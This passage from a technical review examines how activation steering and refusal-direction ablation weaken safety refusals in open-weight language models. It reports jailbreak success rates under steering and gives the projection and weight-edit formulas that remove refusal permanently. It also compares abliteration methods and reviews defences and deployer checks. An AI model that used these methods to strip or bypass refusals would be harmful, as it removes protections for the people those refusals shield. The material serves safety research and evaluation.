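The damage was also hard to predict. Of the 1,000 features, 817 unlocked at least one harmful request. (The paper gives both 353 and 668 as the number that unlocked at least five.) The features that unlocked the most requests, up to 35 each, represented grammar and style. A feature that unlocked a request in one category was often only slightly more likely than average to unlock one in another, so a deployer can't show that a feature is safe by testing it on a few requests.

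Restricting customers to a menu of preset directions makes deliberate attacks harder, but someone who is only adjusting the model's style can still weaken its refusals by accident. Korznikov and colleagues steered a model through a public interface that offered ready-made features at a default strength. When they used a feature for a harmless concept, the model answered harmful requests, in one case right after stating that it would not.

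An attacker who can add any vector can do much more. Korznikov and colleagues averaged several random vectors that had each made a model comply with the same request, one it would otherwise refuse. Adding the average made the model comply with about four times as many other such requests as adding a single random vector did. On two models it worked for more than half of these requests, though on another it worked less well. They call the attack black-box because the attacker never sees the weights, but the attacker must still be allowed to modify activations.

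### Jailbreaks against a steered model

An outsider can also benefit from a vector that only the deployer controls. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered three chat models as a developer might. One vector was meant to reduce refusals of harmless requests, and another to make the models reply in JSON, a structured data format. Both worked. On Gemma 7B, for example, refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and the share of valid JSON replies rose from 69% to 81%.

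Xiong and colleagues then sent the steered models 400 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. The compliance vector raised the share that Llama-3 8B answered from 2% to 38.5%, while lowering its refusals of harmless requests only from 2% to zero. The JSON vector has no obvious connection to safety, but it raised the share that Llama-2 7B answered from zero to 11.5%.

Steering also helped three automated jailbreaks in which the attacker sees only the model's text. CoP combines several persuasion techniques, PAIR repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on the model's replies, and TAP extends PAIR by exploring many rewrites at once. The table gives the attack success rate on Llama-2 7B.

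| Jailbreak | Requests tested | No steering | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77% | 95% | 89% |
| PAIR | 50 | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| TAP | 50 | 20% | 34% | 26% |

With the JSON vector, PAIR succeeded on only two more of the 50 requests, which could be chance. The CoP results are much less likely to be due to chance.

The audit by Li and colleagues tested more vectors, covering nine traits, on six models with 3 to 32 billion weights. In its most striking example, a vector for a trait unrelated to refusal raised the attack success rate against a Qwen model with 14 billion weights from 4% to 42% without a jailbreak. Combined with a simple jailbreak, the same vector raised it to 80%.

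The first of these jumps is far from typical. Li and colleagues report that steering alone usually moved the rate by less than 15 points. For this model, the shift in either direction averaged 3.3 points over all traits and strengths, and 20.6 points when the prompt also told the model which sentence to begin with. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) later tested the same model with a different judge and found that steering alone raised its rate by at most about 5 points, averaged over three traits. The main danger is therefore that steering helps people already trying to jailbreak the model.

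Some vectors made the models safer, but it was hard to predict which ones from the names of the traits. Steering towards sycophancy generally raised the attack success rate, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems lowered it. Steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights also lowered it, but made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

### Why harmless vectors weaken refusals

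Li and colleagues attribute the damage to overlap between the steering vector and the refusal direction. In the two-number example, suppose a vector for a writing style is (−3, 1). Its score along the unit refusal direction (0.6, 0.8) is −1, so each unit of steering strength lowers a prompt's score by 1. At a strength of 2, a harmful prompt's score falls from 3.4 to 1.4, below the cut-off of 2, and the model answers it. Removing the overlap gives (−3, 1) + (0.6, 0.8) = (−2.4, 1.8), and adding this new vector leaves a prompt's score unchanged.

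To test this, they calculated the cosine similarity between each steering vector and the refusal direction. In the tests that dictated the reply's first sentence, for every model except the smallest, this similarity accounted for 85% to 91% of the variation in how much the vectors changed the attack success rate. For the smallest model it accounted for almost none, although the relationship did appear there in the other tests. Each figure is based on only nine vectors.

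The overlap is a good predictor of the shift in attack success, but it may not be the main cause. When Li and colleagues removed it from the vectors, the average shift fell by only about 15% to 25% on the larger models. They suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, and that later layers may recreate part of what the edit removed.

Korznikov and colleagues reject the overlap explanation for their results because the harmful features they checked had almost no similarity to the refusal direction. Random vectors should also have little similarity to it, since the cosine similarity between a random vector and any fixed direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Both findings can be right. Vectors for human traits may overlap with refusal because both come from contrasts in meaning, while a strong random vector may disturb the later layers' processing.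 A large negative overlap is therefore a useful warning, but a vector without overlap can still do damage.

Xiong and colleagues' second explanation concerns the first few words of a reply. They compared the token probabilities of steered and unsteered models and found the largest differences at the start, where a chat model begins either an apology or an answer. A reply that opens with a JSON bracket skips "I'm sorry", and the model tends to continue in the way it began. The compliance vector is less surprising, because they built it by contrasting refusals with compliant replies, so it was likely to point away from refusal.

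### Vectors taken from fine-tuned models

A developer can also take a steering vector from a fine-tuned model, but the vector may transfer behaviour the developer didn't want. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Cao and colleagues tested whether a vector can transfer this effect. They fine-tuned models on insecure code, ran the same coding requests through the original and fine-tuned versions, and added the average difference in hidden states to the original model.

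The table gives the share of replies that were both harmful and coherent on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

On all four models, the vector did more damage than the fine-tuning it came from. Vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical, risky financial and dangerous sports advice had similar effects. Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code did not cause comparable harm, so the content of the training examples matters.

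Cao and colleagues describe these results as broad misalignment, but their two test sets consist of harmful requests, so the scores mainly measure lost refusals. Emergent misalignment originally referred to wider behaviour, such as disturbing answers to open questions about power or society, in models that might still refuse direct requests for harm. The comparison with fine-tuning also depends on the steering strength and layer, which greatly changed the vector's effect.

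### Repairing a vector

Li and Kasneci tried to keep a vector's useful effect while removing its cost to safety. Instead of removing the known refusal direction, they let an optimiser find a direction r, of length 1, to remove:

v′ = v − (r · v) × r

The optimiser searches for the r that best restores refusals of harmful requests. Replies to prompts about the trait must stay close to those the original vector produced, and refusals of harmless requests must not increase.

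The tests covered three models, with vectors for three traits, and used plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak. Three of the jailbreaks were not used in the optimisation. The table gives the average attack success rate.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
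| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the refusal direction helped only modestly, much as in the earlier audit. The learned direction brought the rate close to or below the unsteered level. The repaired vectors kept 88% of the steering effect on the larger Qwen model and slightly strengthened it on the other two models. With the repaired vector, the Llama model refused borderline but harmless requests up to about 4 points more often than with the original.

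Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector can be separated from the useful part. But their formula can do more than remove a harmful part, because removing one freely chosen direction can turn a vector by any angle under 90 degrees. The optimiser may therefore have added a component that promotes refusal, which would explain why both Qwen models ended up safer than without steering. The practical result holds either way, but only for three models and for traits that the researchers chose because they respond well to steering. Their method, CAST, has the same name as an older technique, conditional activation steering.

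The older technique is one of several defences that steer towards refusal. Adding the refusal direction to every prompt makes a model refuse harmless requests too, so conditional steering adds it only when the hidden state resembles that of a harmful prompt. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) replaces this switch with a matrix that calculates a separate steering vector from each hidden state. The matrix is designed to make the vector almost zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction for harmful ones. This is possible only if harmless prompts leave some directions nearly unused. The two-number example has no such directions, but a real hidden state has thousands of dimensions. Sheng and colleagues report stronger refusals under a range of jailbreaks with little loss of general ability. A jailbreak whose hidden state resembles that of a harmless prompt would presumably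 still work.

### Recovering facts that a model was meant to forget

Steering can also reveal information. Developers use a procedure called unlearning to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous material from a trained model without retraining it from the start. The model then no longer answers questions about that material. In 2024, Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues used activation steering to extract information from models that had supposedly unlearned it. This may have worked because unlearning, like refusal training, can stop a model from producing a fact without erasing the fact from its weights.

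Steering may also expose what a model learned during fine-tuning. According to Cao and colleagues, Minder and colleagues showed in 2026 that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. Adding that difference to a model's activations made it write text related to the fine-tuning subject. Someone with both sets of weights could therefore learn roughly what a company's private training data was about. Unlike membership inference, this does not require a candidate text to test.

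Tests of whether steering recovers deleted facts need the same care as tests of inversion. If the prompts used to produce the vector contain the missing fact, the vector may supply it. A model may also guess a well-known fact from context. A sound test would build the vector from prompts that omit the fact and run the same procedure on a model that never saw it. A developer who claims to have deleted a fact from an open-weight model should run such a test, because anyone who downloads the weights can steer the model.

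### How reliable steering is

The same vector at the same strength can change one reply but not another. In the two-number example, adding the difference in means at half strength raises every prompt's score by 2.5. The two harmless prompts go from −1.6 and 1.2 to 0.9 and 3.7, so only the second crosses the cut-off of 2. The effects are uneven in real models too. Li and colleagues cite studies in which the effects of steering varied widely, carried over poorly to new kinds of prompt and were often negligible. Another study they cite raises doubts about whether steering has any advantage over writing a better prompt.

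Increasing the steering strength increases the effect only up to a point, because too much steering moves the hidden states far from any that the later layers processed in training. When Cao and colleagues raised the strength in steps on Qwen3.5-27B, the share of coherent harmful replies rose from 0.3% to 37.4%, then fell to 12.8% and finally to zero. At the highest strength, only 4 of 313 replies were coherent enough to count, so the fall does not mean the model had become safe again.

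Studies treat incoherent replies differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Suppose a steered model gives 10 harmful answers, 40 refusals and 50 incoherent replies. Korznikov and colleagues would report that 10% of replies were harmful, because they count incoherent replies as safe. Li and colleagues would report 20%, because they leave incoherent replies out of the total. A deployer could not tell from either figure alone that half of the replies are useless.

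### What to check before shipping a steering vector

Before building a vector, a deployer should check whether a prompt has the same effect, since a prompt avoids the risk altogether. If a vector is needed, it is safer to compute it from example pairs that the deployer has inspected, because a vector or set of pairs from a stranger may hide a second effect. If the vector comes from a fine-tuned model, the deployer also needs to know what the training data contained.

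Two measurements can reveal problems early with little effort. The first is the vector's overlap with the refusal direction. The second, for features from a sparse autoencoder, is how many close neighbours a feature has. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) suggests checking this because steering with a feature may also activate its neighbours. Neither measurement can show that a vector is safe.

The main test should compare the model with and without steering on the same requests. Xiong and colleagues recommend attacking the exact configuration that will be deployed, and repeating the tests whenever the vector, layer or strength changes. If customers can adjust the strength, the tests should cover the full range available to them, in both directions. Any combinations of vectors that customers can create should be tested separately.

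The harmful requests should cover many subjects, because a vector may leave refusals intact on one subject and weaken them on another. The number of requests also matters, because a steered model that refuses all of 100 requests could still have a true failure rate as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). If it refuses all of 1,000, that limit falls to 0.3%. The deployer should also run several jailbreaks, including some that adapt to the model's replies, since much of the damage in these studies appeared only under attack.

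The same runs should record how often the model refuses harmless requests, how many replies are incoherent, and whether the vector still has its intended effect. If the vector fails, the deployer can try a lower strength or a repair such as Li and Kasneci's, then test again with requests and jailbreaks that were not used in the repair.

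## Removing refusal by ablating its direction

Refusal ablation deletes each hidden state's component along the refusal direction, whereas steering adds the same vector to every hidden state. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that deleting a single direction stopped most refusals in 13 open-weight chat models. Researchers have since found several refusal directions within the same model and disagree about how many an attacker has to remove.

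### The founding experiment

The 13 models had 1.8 to 72 billion weights and came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. For each model, Arditi and colleagues computed differences in means from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. This gave one candidate vector for each combination of layer and template token after the instruction.

The researchers kept the candidate direction that did best on a small set of held-out instructions. Removing it had to stop refusals without noticeably changing the model's predictions on harmless prompts, and adding it had to cause refusals. Their "refusal direction" is therefore the best of the candidates they tested, and others may have worked almost as well.

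In one of two tests of the chosen direction, researchers removed it at every layer and token position while the models answered 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The unmodified models refused nearly all the requests. With the direction removed, they refused far fewer, and a separate judge model rated many of the replies as unsafe.

In the other test, Arditi and colleagues added the vector while the models answered 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse those too. One Gemma model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. They conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. They are less certain what it represents, and say it might be harm or danger, or no concept with a simple name.

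They also found that a jailbreak can work through the same direction. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually meaningless to a reader, that makes a model answer a harmful request when appended to it. In the smallest Qwen model, harmful requests normally produced hidden states far along the refusal direction, and appending random text made little difference. Appending an adversarial suffix moved the hidden states back to about the level of harmless requests. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction also attended to the suffix instead of the request. This evidence comes from one suffix on one small model.

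### The projection

Ablation replaces each hidden state x with

x′ = x − r(r · x)

where r is the refusal direction with length 1. The product r · x is the hidden state's position along r, and multiplying it by r gives the part of x that lies in that direction.

Take the unit direction (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier two-number example and a hidden state of (5, 2). Its position along r is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6, so the part to remove is 4.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.76, 3.68). The result is

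x′ = (5, 2) − (2.76, 3.68) = (2.24, −1.68)

Its position along r is 0.6 × 2.24 − 0.8 × 1.68 = 0, so nothing is left in that direction.

Subtracting a fixed vector is less precise than ablation, which sets all four scores in the earlier example to exactly 0. The two harmful prompts scored 3.4 and 6.2, and the model refuses above a cut-off of 2. Subtracting 2.5 from each score brings the first below the cut-off but leaves the second at 3.7, so the model would still refuse it. Subtracting 5 is enough for both, but it also lowers the harmless prompts from −1.6 and 1.2 to −6.6 and −3.8, far outside the range the later layers normally receive.

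Ablation therefore also changes the activations of harmless prompts, though usually by less. The example exaggerates the loss because it deletes one of only two dimensions, whereas ablation in gpt-oss would delete one of 2,880.

Arditi and colleagues project the direction out before and after every attention block and feed-forward network. If they removed it only once, a later layer could detect from the remaining information that the request is harmful and add the direction back.

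### Making the change permanent

Ablation at run time lasts only as long as special software intercepts the hidden states. Editing the weights has the same effect without that software. Each attention block or feed-forward network ends with a matrix W that turns some internal vector t into an addition to the residual stream:

x_after = x_before + Wt

Ablating the result gives

x_after − r(r · x_after) = [x_before − r(r · x_before)] + [Wt − r(r · Wt)]

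If x_before already has no component along r, the first bracket is just x_before. The second bracket is the layer's addition with its own component along r removed. An attacker can build that removal into the matrix itself:

W′ = W − r rᵀW

Here rᵀ is r written as a row, so r rᵀW is the part of the matrix that writes along r.

Suppose the hidden state is (2.24, −1.68) and the next layer adds (1, 2). With run-time ablation, the sum is first (3.24, 0.32), whose position along r is 2.2. Subtracting 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76) leaves (1.92, −1.44). With edited weights, the layer instead adds (1, 2) − (1.32, 1.76) = (−0.32, 0.24), and the sum is again (1.92, −1.44).

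The attacker also edits the token embedding table in the same way, so the residual stream starts with no component along r. Later additions then cannot introduce one, and the edited model computes what the original would under run-time ablation, apart from rounding. The proof assumes that each matrix writes directly to a single residual stream. An architecture with several parallel streams, like DeepSeek's V4, would need its own version of the proof.

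The change persists once someone saves the edited weights. The new file has the same size and structure as the original and runs in ordinary software. Arditi and colleagues estimate that the whole procedure costs less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion weights. It requires harmful instructions but, unlike fine-tuning to remove refusals, no harmful answers. They argue that the method only slightly lowers the barrier to misuse, because fine-tuning could already remove a model's refusals.

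### How many requests the edited models answer

Arditi and colleagues also tested the edited weights on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a benchmark for comparing jailbreaks. A classifier judged the responses. They ran the test with and without each model's default system prompt, the instructions placed before the user's message. The last column of the table gives results for GCG, a method that optimises a separate adversarial suffix for each request.

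| Model | No attack | Edited weights, with system prompt | Edited weights, no system prompt | GCG, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% | Not reported |

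The system prompt makes a difference of only seven requests out of 159 for Qwen 7B, but 91 for Llama-2 7B. Anyone who has the weights can leave out the system prompt, so the figures without it are the right ones for judging an open-weight model. The figures with it are more relevant to a hosted service where customers can modify activations but the provider controls the system prompt.

Llama-2's default prompt contains explicit safety instructions, while Qwen's is minimal. A follow-up analysis suggested that the wording explains only part of the difference and the two families may respond differently to system prompts in general.

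The Llama-2 results are also early evidence that refusal has more than one source. With the direction deleted and the system prompt in place, the 13-billion-weight model still gave no harmful answer to 93% of the requests. It answered many of them once the system prompt was removed, so something other than the deleted direction must have been making it refuse. The chat templates that Arditi and colleagues list contain no system prompt, so their difference in means may have missed a part of refusal that appears only when a system prompt is present.

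### Passing both tests does not make a direction unique

A hypothetical model computes two scores for every request, a and b, along perpendicular directions, and refuses when a + b is more than 4. A harmful request scores 3 on both and a harmless one scores 0 on both. Deleting either direction lowers the harmful request's total from 6 to 3, so the model answers. Adding 5 along either direction makes it refuse the harmless request. Each direction therefore passes both tests in the founding experiment. A researcher might count two refusal directions, although the model uses only the sum of the two scores and an attacker needs to remove just one direction.

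If the model instead refuses when either score is above 2, adding 5 along either direction still causes a refusal. But if an attacker removes only the first direction, the second score stays at 3 and the model still refuses, so the attacker has to remove both.

The number of directions an attacker must remove can therefore differ from the number that represent refusal. An assessor mainly needs to know how many must be removed, but much of the later research measures how many represent refusal.

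### Cones and independent directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, search for refusal directions by training instead of averaging. They start from a random vector and adjust it until removing it makes the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. On models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, the trained directions disabled refusal about as well as the difference in means.

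They then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone consists of every vector of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b's are directions at right angles to each other and no λ is negative. With two of them, drawn as the axes of a graph, the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane. Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 random directions from each cone and removed them one at a time. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although more of the sampled directions performed poorly as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones than smaller ones.

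An attacker has to remove only one direction from a good five-dimensional cone, because removing any direction in it disables refusal. If anything, this makes the attacker's search easier. A cone can also form around a single quantity. In the imaginary model that adds its two scores, that quantity is the total, and deleting any direction between the two axes brings the harmful request's total to 3 or less.

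Wollschläger and colleagues found that deleting one refusal direction also weakened a second one at right angles to it in later layers, because those layers are non-linear. They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, under which deleting either direction must not change how strongly the other appears at any layer. They still found several directions that met it. Each new one disabled refusal less well than those before it, but all did better than random vectors.

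The best evidence that removing more directions helps comes from Wollschläger and colleagues' experiments on Gemma 2 2B. The attack success rate rose with each additional independent direction they removed, and from four directions upwards it exceeded the rate for the difference in means. Further directions added little. Combining differences in means from several layers gave no such improvement. They conclude that separate mechanisms drive refusal. However, they trained all their directions towards the same target replies, which they had generated using the difference in means, so they could have missed directions that work very differently.

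A search by training could also find directions that the model never uses in practice. But a test on one of the independent directions showed that input text alone can suppress it. Adversarial suffixes optimised to do this got harmful answers 36% of the time, about as often as deleting the direction did.

*SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) finds several refusal directions in the harmful prompts themselves. It uses a self-organising map, a set of points that training moves towards the data until they are spread across it. Each point represents a different group of harmful prompts and gives its own refusal direction. A map with a single point settles on the average of all the harmful prompts, so the ordinary difference in means is a special case. The researcher chooses the number of points, so the number of directions found does not measure how many the model has.

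Removing several directions is hardly more difficult than removing one. If the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the formula becomes

x′ = x − r₁(r₁ · x) − r₂(r₂ · x) − … − rₖ(rₖ · x)

and the weight edit changes in the same way. The attacker risks more damage to the model's other abilities with each direction, but a developer should not treat a refusal subspace of four or five dimensions as a safeguard in itself.

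### Recognising harm and declining to answer

A difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts can mix a model's recognition of harm with its tendency to refuse. To separate the two, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, using three chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

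At the last token of the user's instruction, the hidden states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model went on to answer still resembled other harmful requests. At the last token of the chat template, just before the reply, they grouped by whether the model refused, and the same request resembled harmless ones. Deleting the template tokens after the instruction made the models refuse less often. The Llama-3 model's refusal rate fell from 96% to 59%. This suggests that much of the decision to refuse forms at those tokens.

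Zhao and colleagues computed one difference in means at each position. In Llama-2, the resulting harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests made the Llama-3 model refuse up to 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction raised this to as much as 100%. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals.

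To separate the two effects, they followed each request with a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". The right answer for a harmless request, such as one about switching off the lights in a room, is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to such requests tended to change the answer to "Certainly", as if the model now took them to be dangerous, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests made the model call them harmless, but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

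The test has a weakness, because "No" is also used to refuse. The refusal direction may make negative words more likely whether or not the model represents the request as harmful. That would still support Zhao and colleagues' main conclusion that the direction affects the form of the reply more than the assessment of harm behind it. A model without its refusal direction may therefore still represent a request as harmful. In a related experiment, fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests hardly changed their harmfulness signal.

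This also helps explain why jailbreaks differ. Adversarial suffixes and jailbreak templates mostly suppressed the refusal signal and often left the harmfulness signal high, while some persuasive rewordings lowered both.

Knowledge of dangerous subjects seems to be separate from refusal too. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested two models with 8 billion weights on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked each question once with its answer options and once as an open question. When given the answer options, the models almost never refused, even on questions they usually refused in open form, and they answered those questions about as accurately as the rest.

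In Llama-3.1, the open-ended questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. In multiple-choice form, the same questions had a similarity below 0.04, close to that of ordinary harmless prompts. Deleting the direction had almost no effect on which answers the model chose, which suggests that the direction does not encode the knowledge needed to answer. The pattern was much weaker in Qwen3.

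Refusal ablation can therefore expose knowledge already in the model, but it is unlikely to add knowledge that the developer kept out of the training data. For the same reason, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge provides little evidence of how well a model's refusals work.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are not dangerous. They may lack information, be unable to perform the task, or have no body to do what the user describes. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference in means for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete questions and harmless requests that sound harmful. They tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B.

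In Gemma, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were almost at right angles. Safety refusals formed one group, while refusals due to missing information or abilities formed another.

Despite these differences, steering along the directions had similar effects. Joad and colleagues used a test set of 100 requests that the model should decline and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the model refused exactly half of each group without steering. With steering, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the first group and 93% to 100% of the second, whichever of the 11 directions they added. The refusals differed mainly in their wording. For example, one direction produced expressions of confusion, and another produced reminders that the model is not human.

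The paper describes this as a single control knob for refusal. But at these strengths Gemma refused almost everything, which would hide differences between the directions. The direction for incomplete questions was also an exception, raising Llama's refusal rates to only 65% and 70% and leaving Qwen's at 50% and 47%, about where they had started.

Removing a direction produced larger differences. The table gives the share of previously refused requests that each model no longer refused after Joad and colleagues removed one direction. The mixed direction comes from prompts sampled from all 11 categories.

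| Model | Median of the 11 category directions | Best category direction | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 6.5% | 73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 19.5% | 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.3% | 14.1% | 81.1% |

Ablating a direction computed from one category of requests usually had little effect on refusals across the whole range, but ablating one computed from a varied sample removed most of them. This may be because the mixed direction overlaps with the direction for each kind of refusal. Suppose two kinds of refusal have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model refuses when the hidden state's component along either one is above 3. A sample containing both kinds would give a mixed direction of about (0.71, 0.71), scaled to length 1. Removing it turns a hidden state of (4, 0) into (2, −2) and one of (0, 4) into (−2, 2). Both states are now below the cut-off, although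 part of each refusal direction remains.

Joad and colleagues found a similar overlap among sparse-autoencoder features. A core set of features appeared across the categories, while others were specific to one subject or style of refusal. Steering with about ten of the refusal features made the models refuse more, and steering with random features had a much weaker effect.

Some of the low figures for single categories are hard to explain. Ablating the direction from general safety prompts removed only 14.1% of Llama's refusals and 1.8% of Gemma's, but the text of Joad and colleagues' paper describes safety refusals as collapsing after this ablation. Arditi and colleagues had disabled most refusals in the same Llama model with a direction from harmful prompts. Joad and colleagues estimated each category's direction from only 32 prompts of each type, and may have settled on less effective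 candidates. The mixed direction's success is more useful to an assessor, because an attacker will use whichever direction works best.

Refusal in these models involves several directions, but an attacker can disable most of it by removing one well-chosen direction. Removing the mixed direction left 13% to 31% of refusals in place, so an attacker may gain something by removing more directions.

### Models that reason before they answer

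An ordinary chat model has to begin its reply with either a refusal or an answer. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, a long working text about the request, and whether it refuses may be determined at any point in that text. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied where this happens in four open-weight models. Developers had trained three of them to imitate a larger reasoning model and the fourth, gpt-oss-20b, to reason about safety rules in its chain of thought.

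They generated up to five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts and up to five replies from each chain. In all four models, replies from different chains varied more than replies from the same chain, so the chain affects the outcome, which is not always fixed before the reasoning starts.

On prompts where the outcome depended on the chain of thought, the first sentence of the chain often determined whether one of the imitating models, a version of Llama with 8 billion weights, complied. For one request, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00, where 1 is full compliance. In gpt-oss-20b, the decision formed more gradually.

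Yamaguchi and colleagues computed one refusal direction from the end of the prompt and another from the chain of thought, and removed each in turn. The table gives the share of 487 test prompts that the models refused, counting unfinished replies as refusals. Some of these prompts were borderline rather than clearly harmful.

| Model | Before ablation | End-of-prompt direction removed | Chain-of-thought direction removed |
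|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama 8B, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 7B, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |

The attack looks less reliable on the 24 prompts that all four models had always refused, which were probably among the most clearly harmful. After the two directions were removed separately, gpt-oss-20b had average compliance scores of 0.56 and 0.52 on these prompts, and Qwen3 had scores of 0.60 and 0.50. The two directions had low cosine similarity, which suggests that reasoning models, too, represent refusal in more than one direction. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not report removing both together, so their results don't show how many directions an attacker would need to remove for a more reliable effect.

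Removal also did more damage to other abilities. Scores on three difficult reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30% in relative terms, so a model that had solved 50% of the problems might then solve 35% to 47.5%. In the founding study, by contrast, the scores of the largest model from each family changed by at most 1.5 percentage points on three tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics. In gpt-oss-20b, removing the end-of-prompt direction also raised the share of unfinished replies on the 24 prompts from 2.4% to 39.9%, as some chains of thought repeated themselves or turned into gibberish.

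Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in reasoning models. That fits their results, but the newer of the two studies used much harder tests. A small disturbance also has more chances to cause an error in a long chain of thought. Running the same difficult tests on ordinary chat models, before and after ablation, would show how much of the extra damage comes from reasoning itself.

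## Checking what a model is like after refusal has been removed

Studies of refusal ablation often report only the share of harmful requests that the edited model still refuses. Suppose an edited model refuses 10 of 100 harmful requests, answers 40 usefully, answers 35 vaguely or wrongly, and produces gibberish for 15. By that measure, the attack worked on 90 requests, but the attacker got useful answers to only 40. The refusal rate also doesn't measure whether the model has become worse at programming or behaves differently on subjects it never refused to discuss.

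An assessor therefore needs to find out whether the model still refuses, whether its answers are useful, which abilities it has lost, and how else it has changed.

### Whether newer models keep more of their refusals

The developer of a recent removal method reports that ablating a direction works well on older models but often fails on the latest ones. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested this on five pairs of open-weight models, each an older and a newer release from the same family.

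Three of the methods remove directions. The first removes the ordinary difference in means, the second adjusts that direction so that removing it does less damage on harmless prompts, and the third removes several directions found with a self-organising map. The newer method, arbitrary-rank ablation, instead optimises changes to the weight matrices so that their outputs for harmful prompts resemble their outputs for harmless ones, while the outputs for harmless prompts stay the same.

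Young tried 100 edits for each model and method, and kept the one that left the fewest refusals on a set of tuning prompts without shifting the model's predictions beyond a fixed limit. An automatic judge called WildGuard then labelled the replies to 972 other harmful prompts. The table gives the percentage of these prompts that the older and newer releases still refused.

| Older → newer release | Unedited | Difference in means | Adjusted direction | Several directions | Optimised edit |
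|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8 → 89.9 | 47.4 → 74.3 | 3.9 → 14.0 | 42.7 → 38.0 | 6.1 → 40.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | 88.3 → 89.3 | 73.8 → 90.1 | 45.2 → 40.4 | 65.2 → 67.8 | 26.6 → 0.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2 → 84.1 | 33.5 → 68.3 | 3.6 → 65.0 | 27.3 → 41.7 | 13.3 → 10.8 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 → Mistral-Small-3.2 | 55.7 → 73.6 | 32.8 → 28.5 | 6.9 → 4.0 | 3.7 → 7.2 | 4.9 → 4.2 |
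| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1 → 88.5 | 20.6 → 54.6 | 13.8 → 18.0 | 12.2 → 21.9 | 4.7 → 18.9 |

Averaged over the direction-based methods, the difference in remaining refusal between the newer release and the older one ranged from 1 point lower (Mistral) to 37 points higher (OLMo). After the optimised edit, it ranged from 26 points lower (Gemma) to 34 points higher (Qwen).

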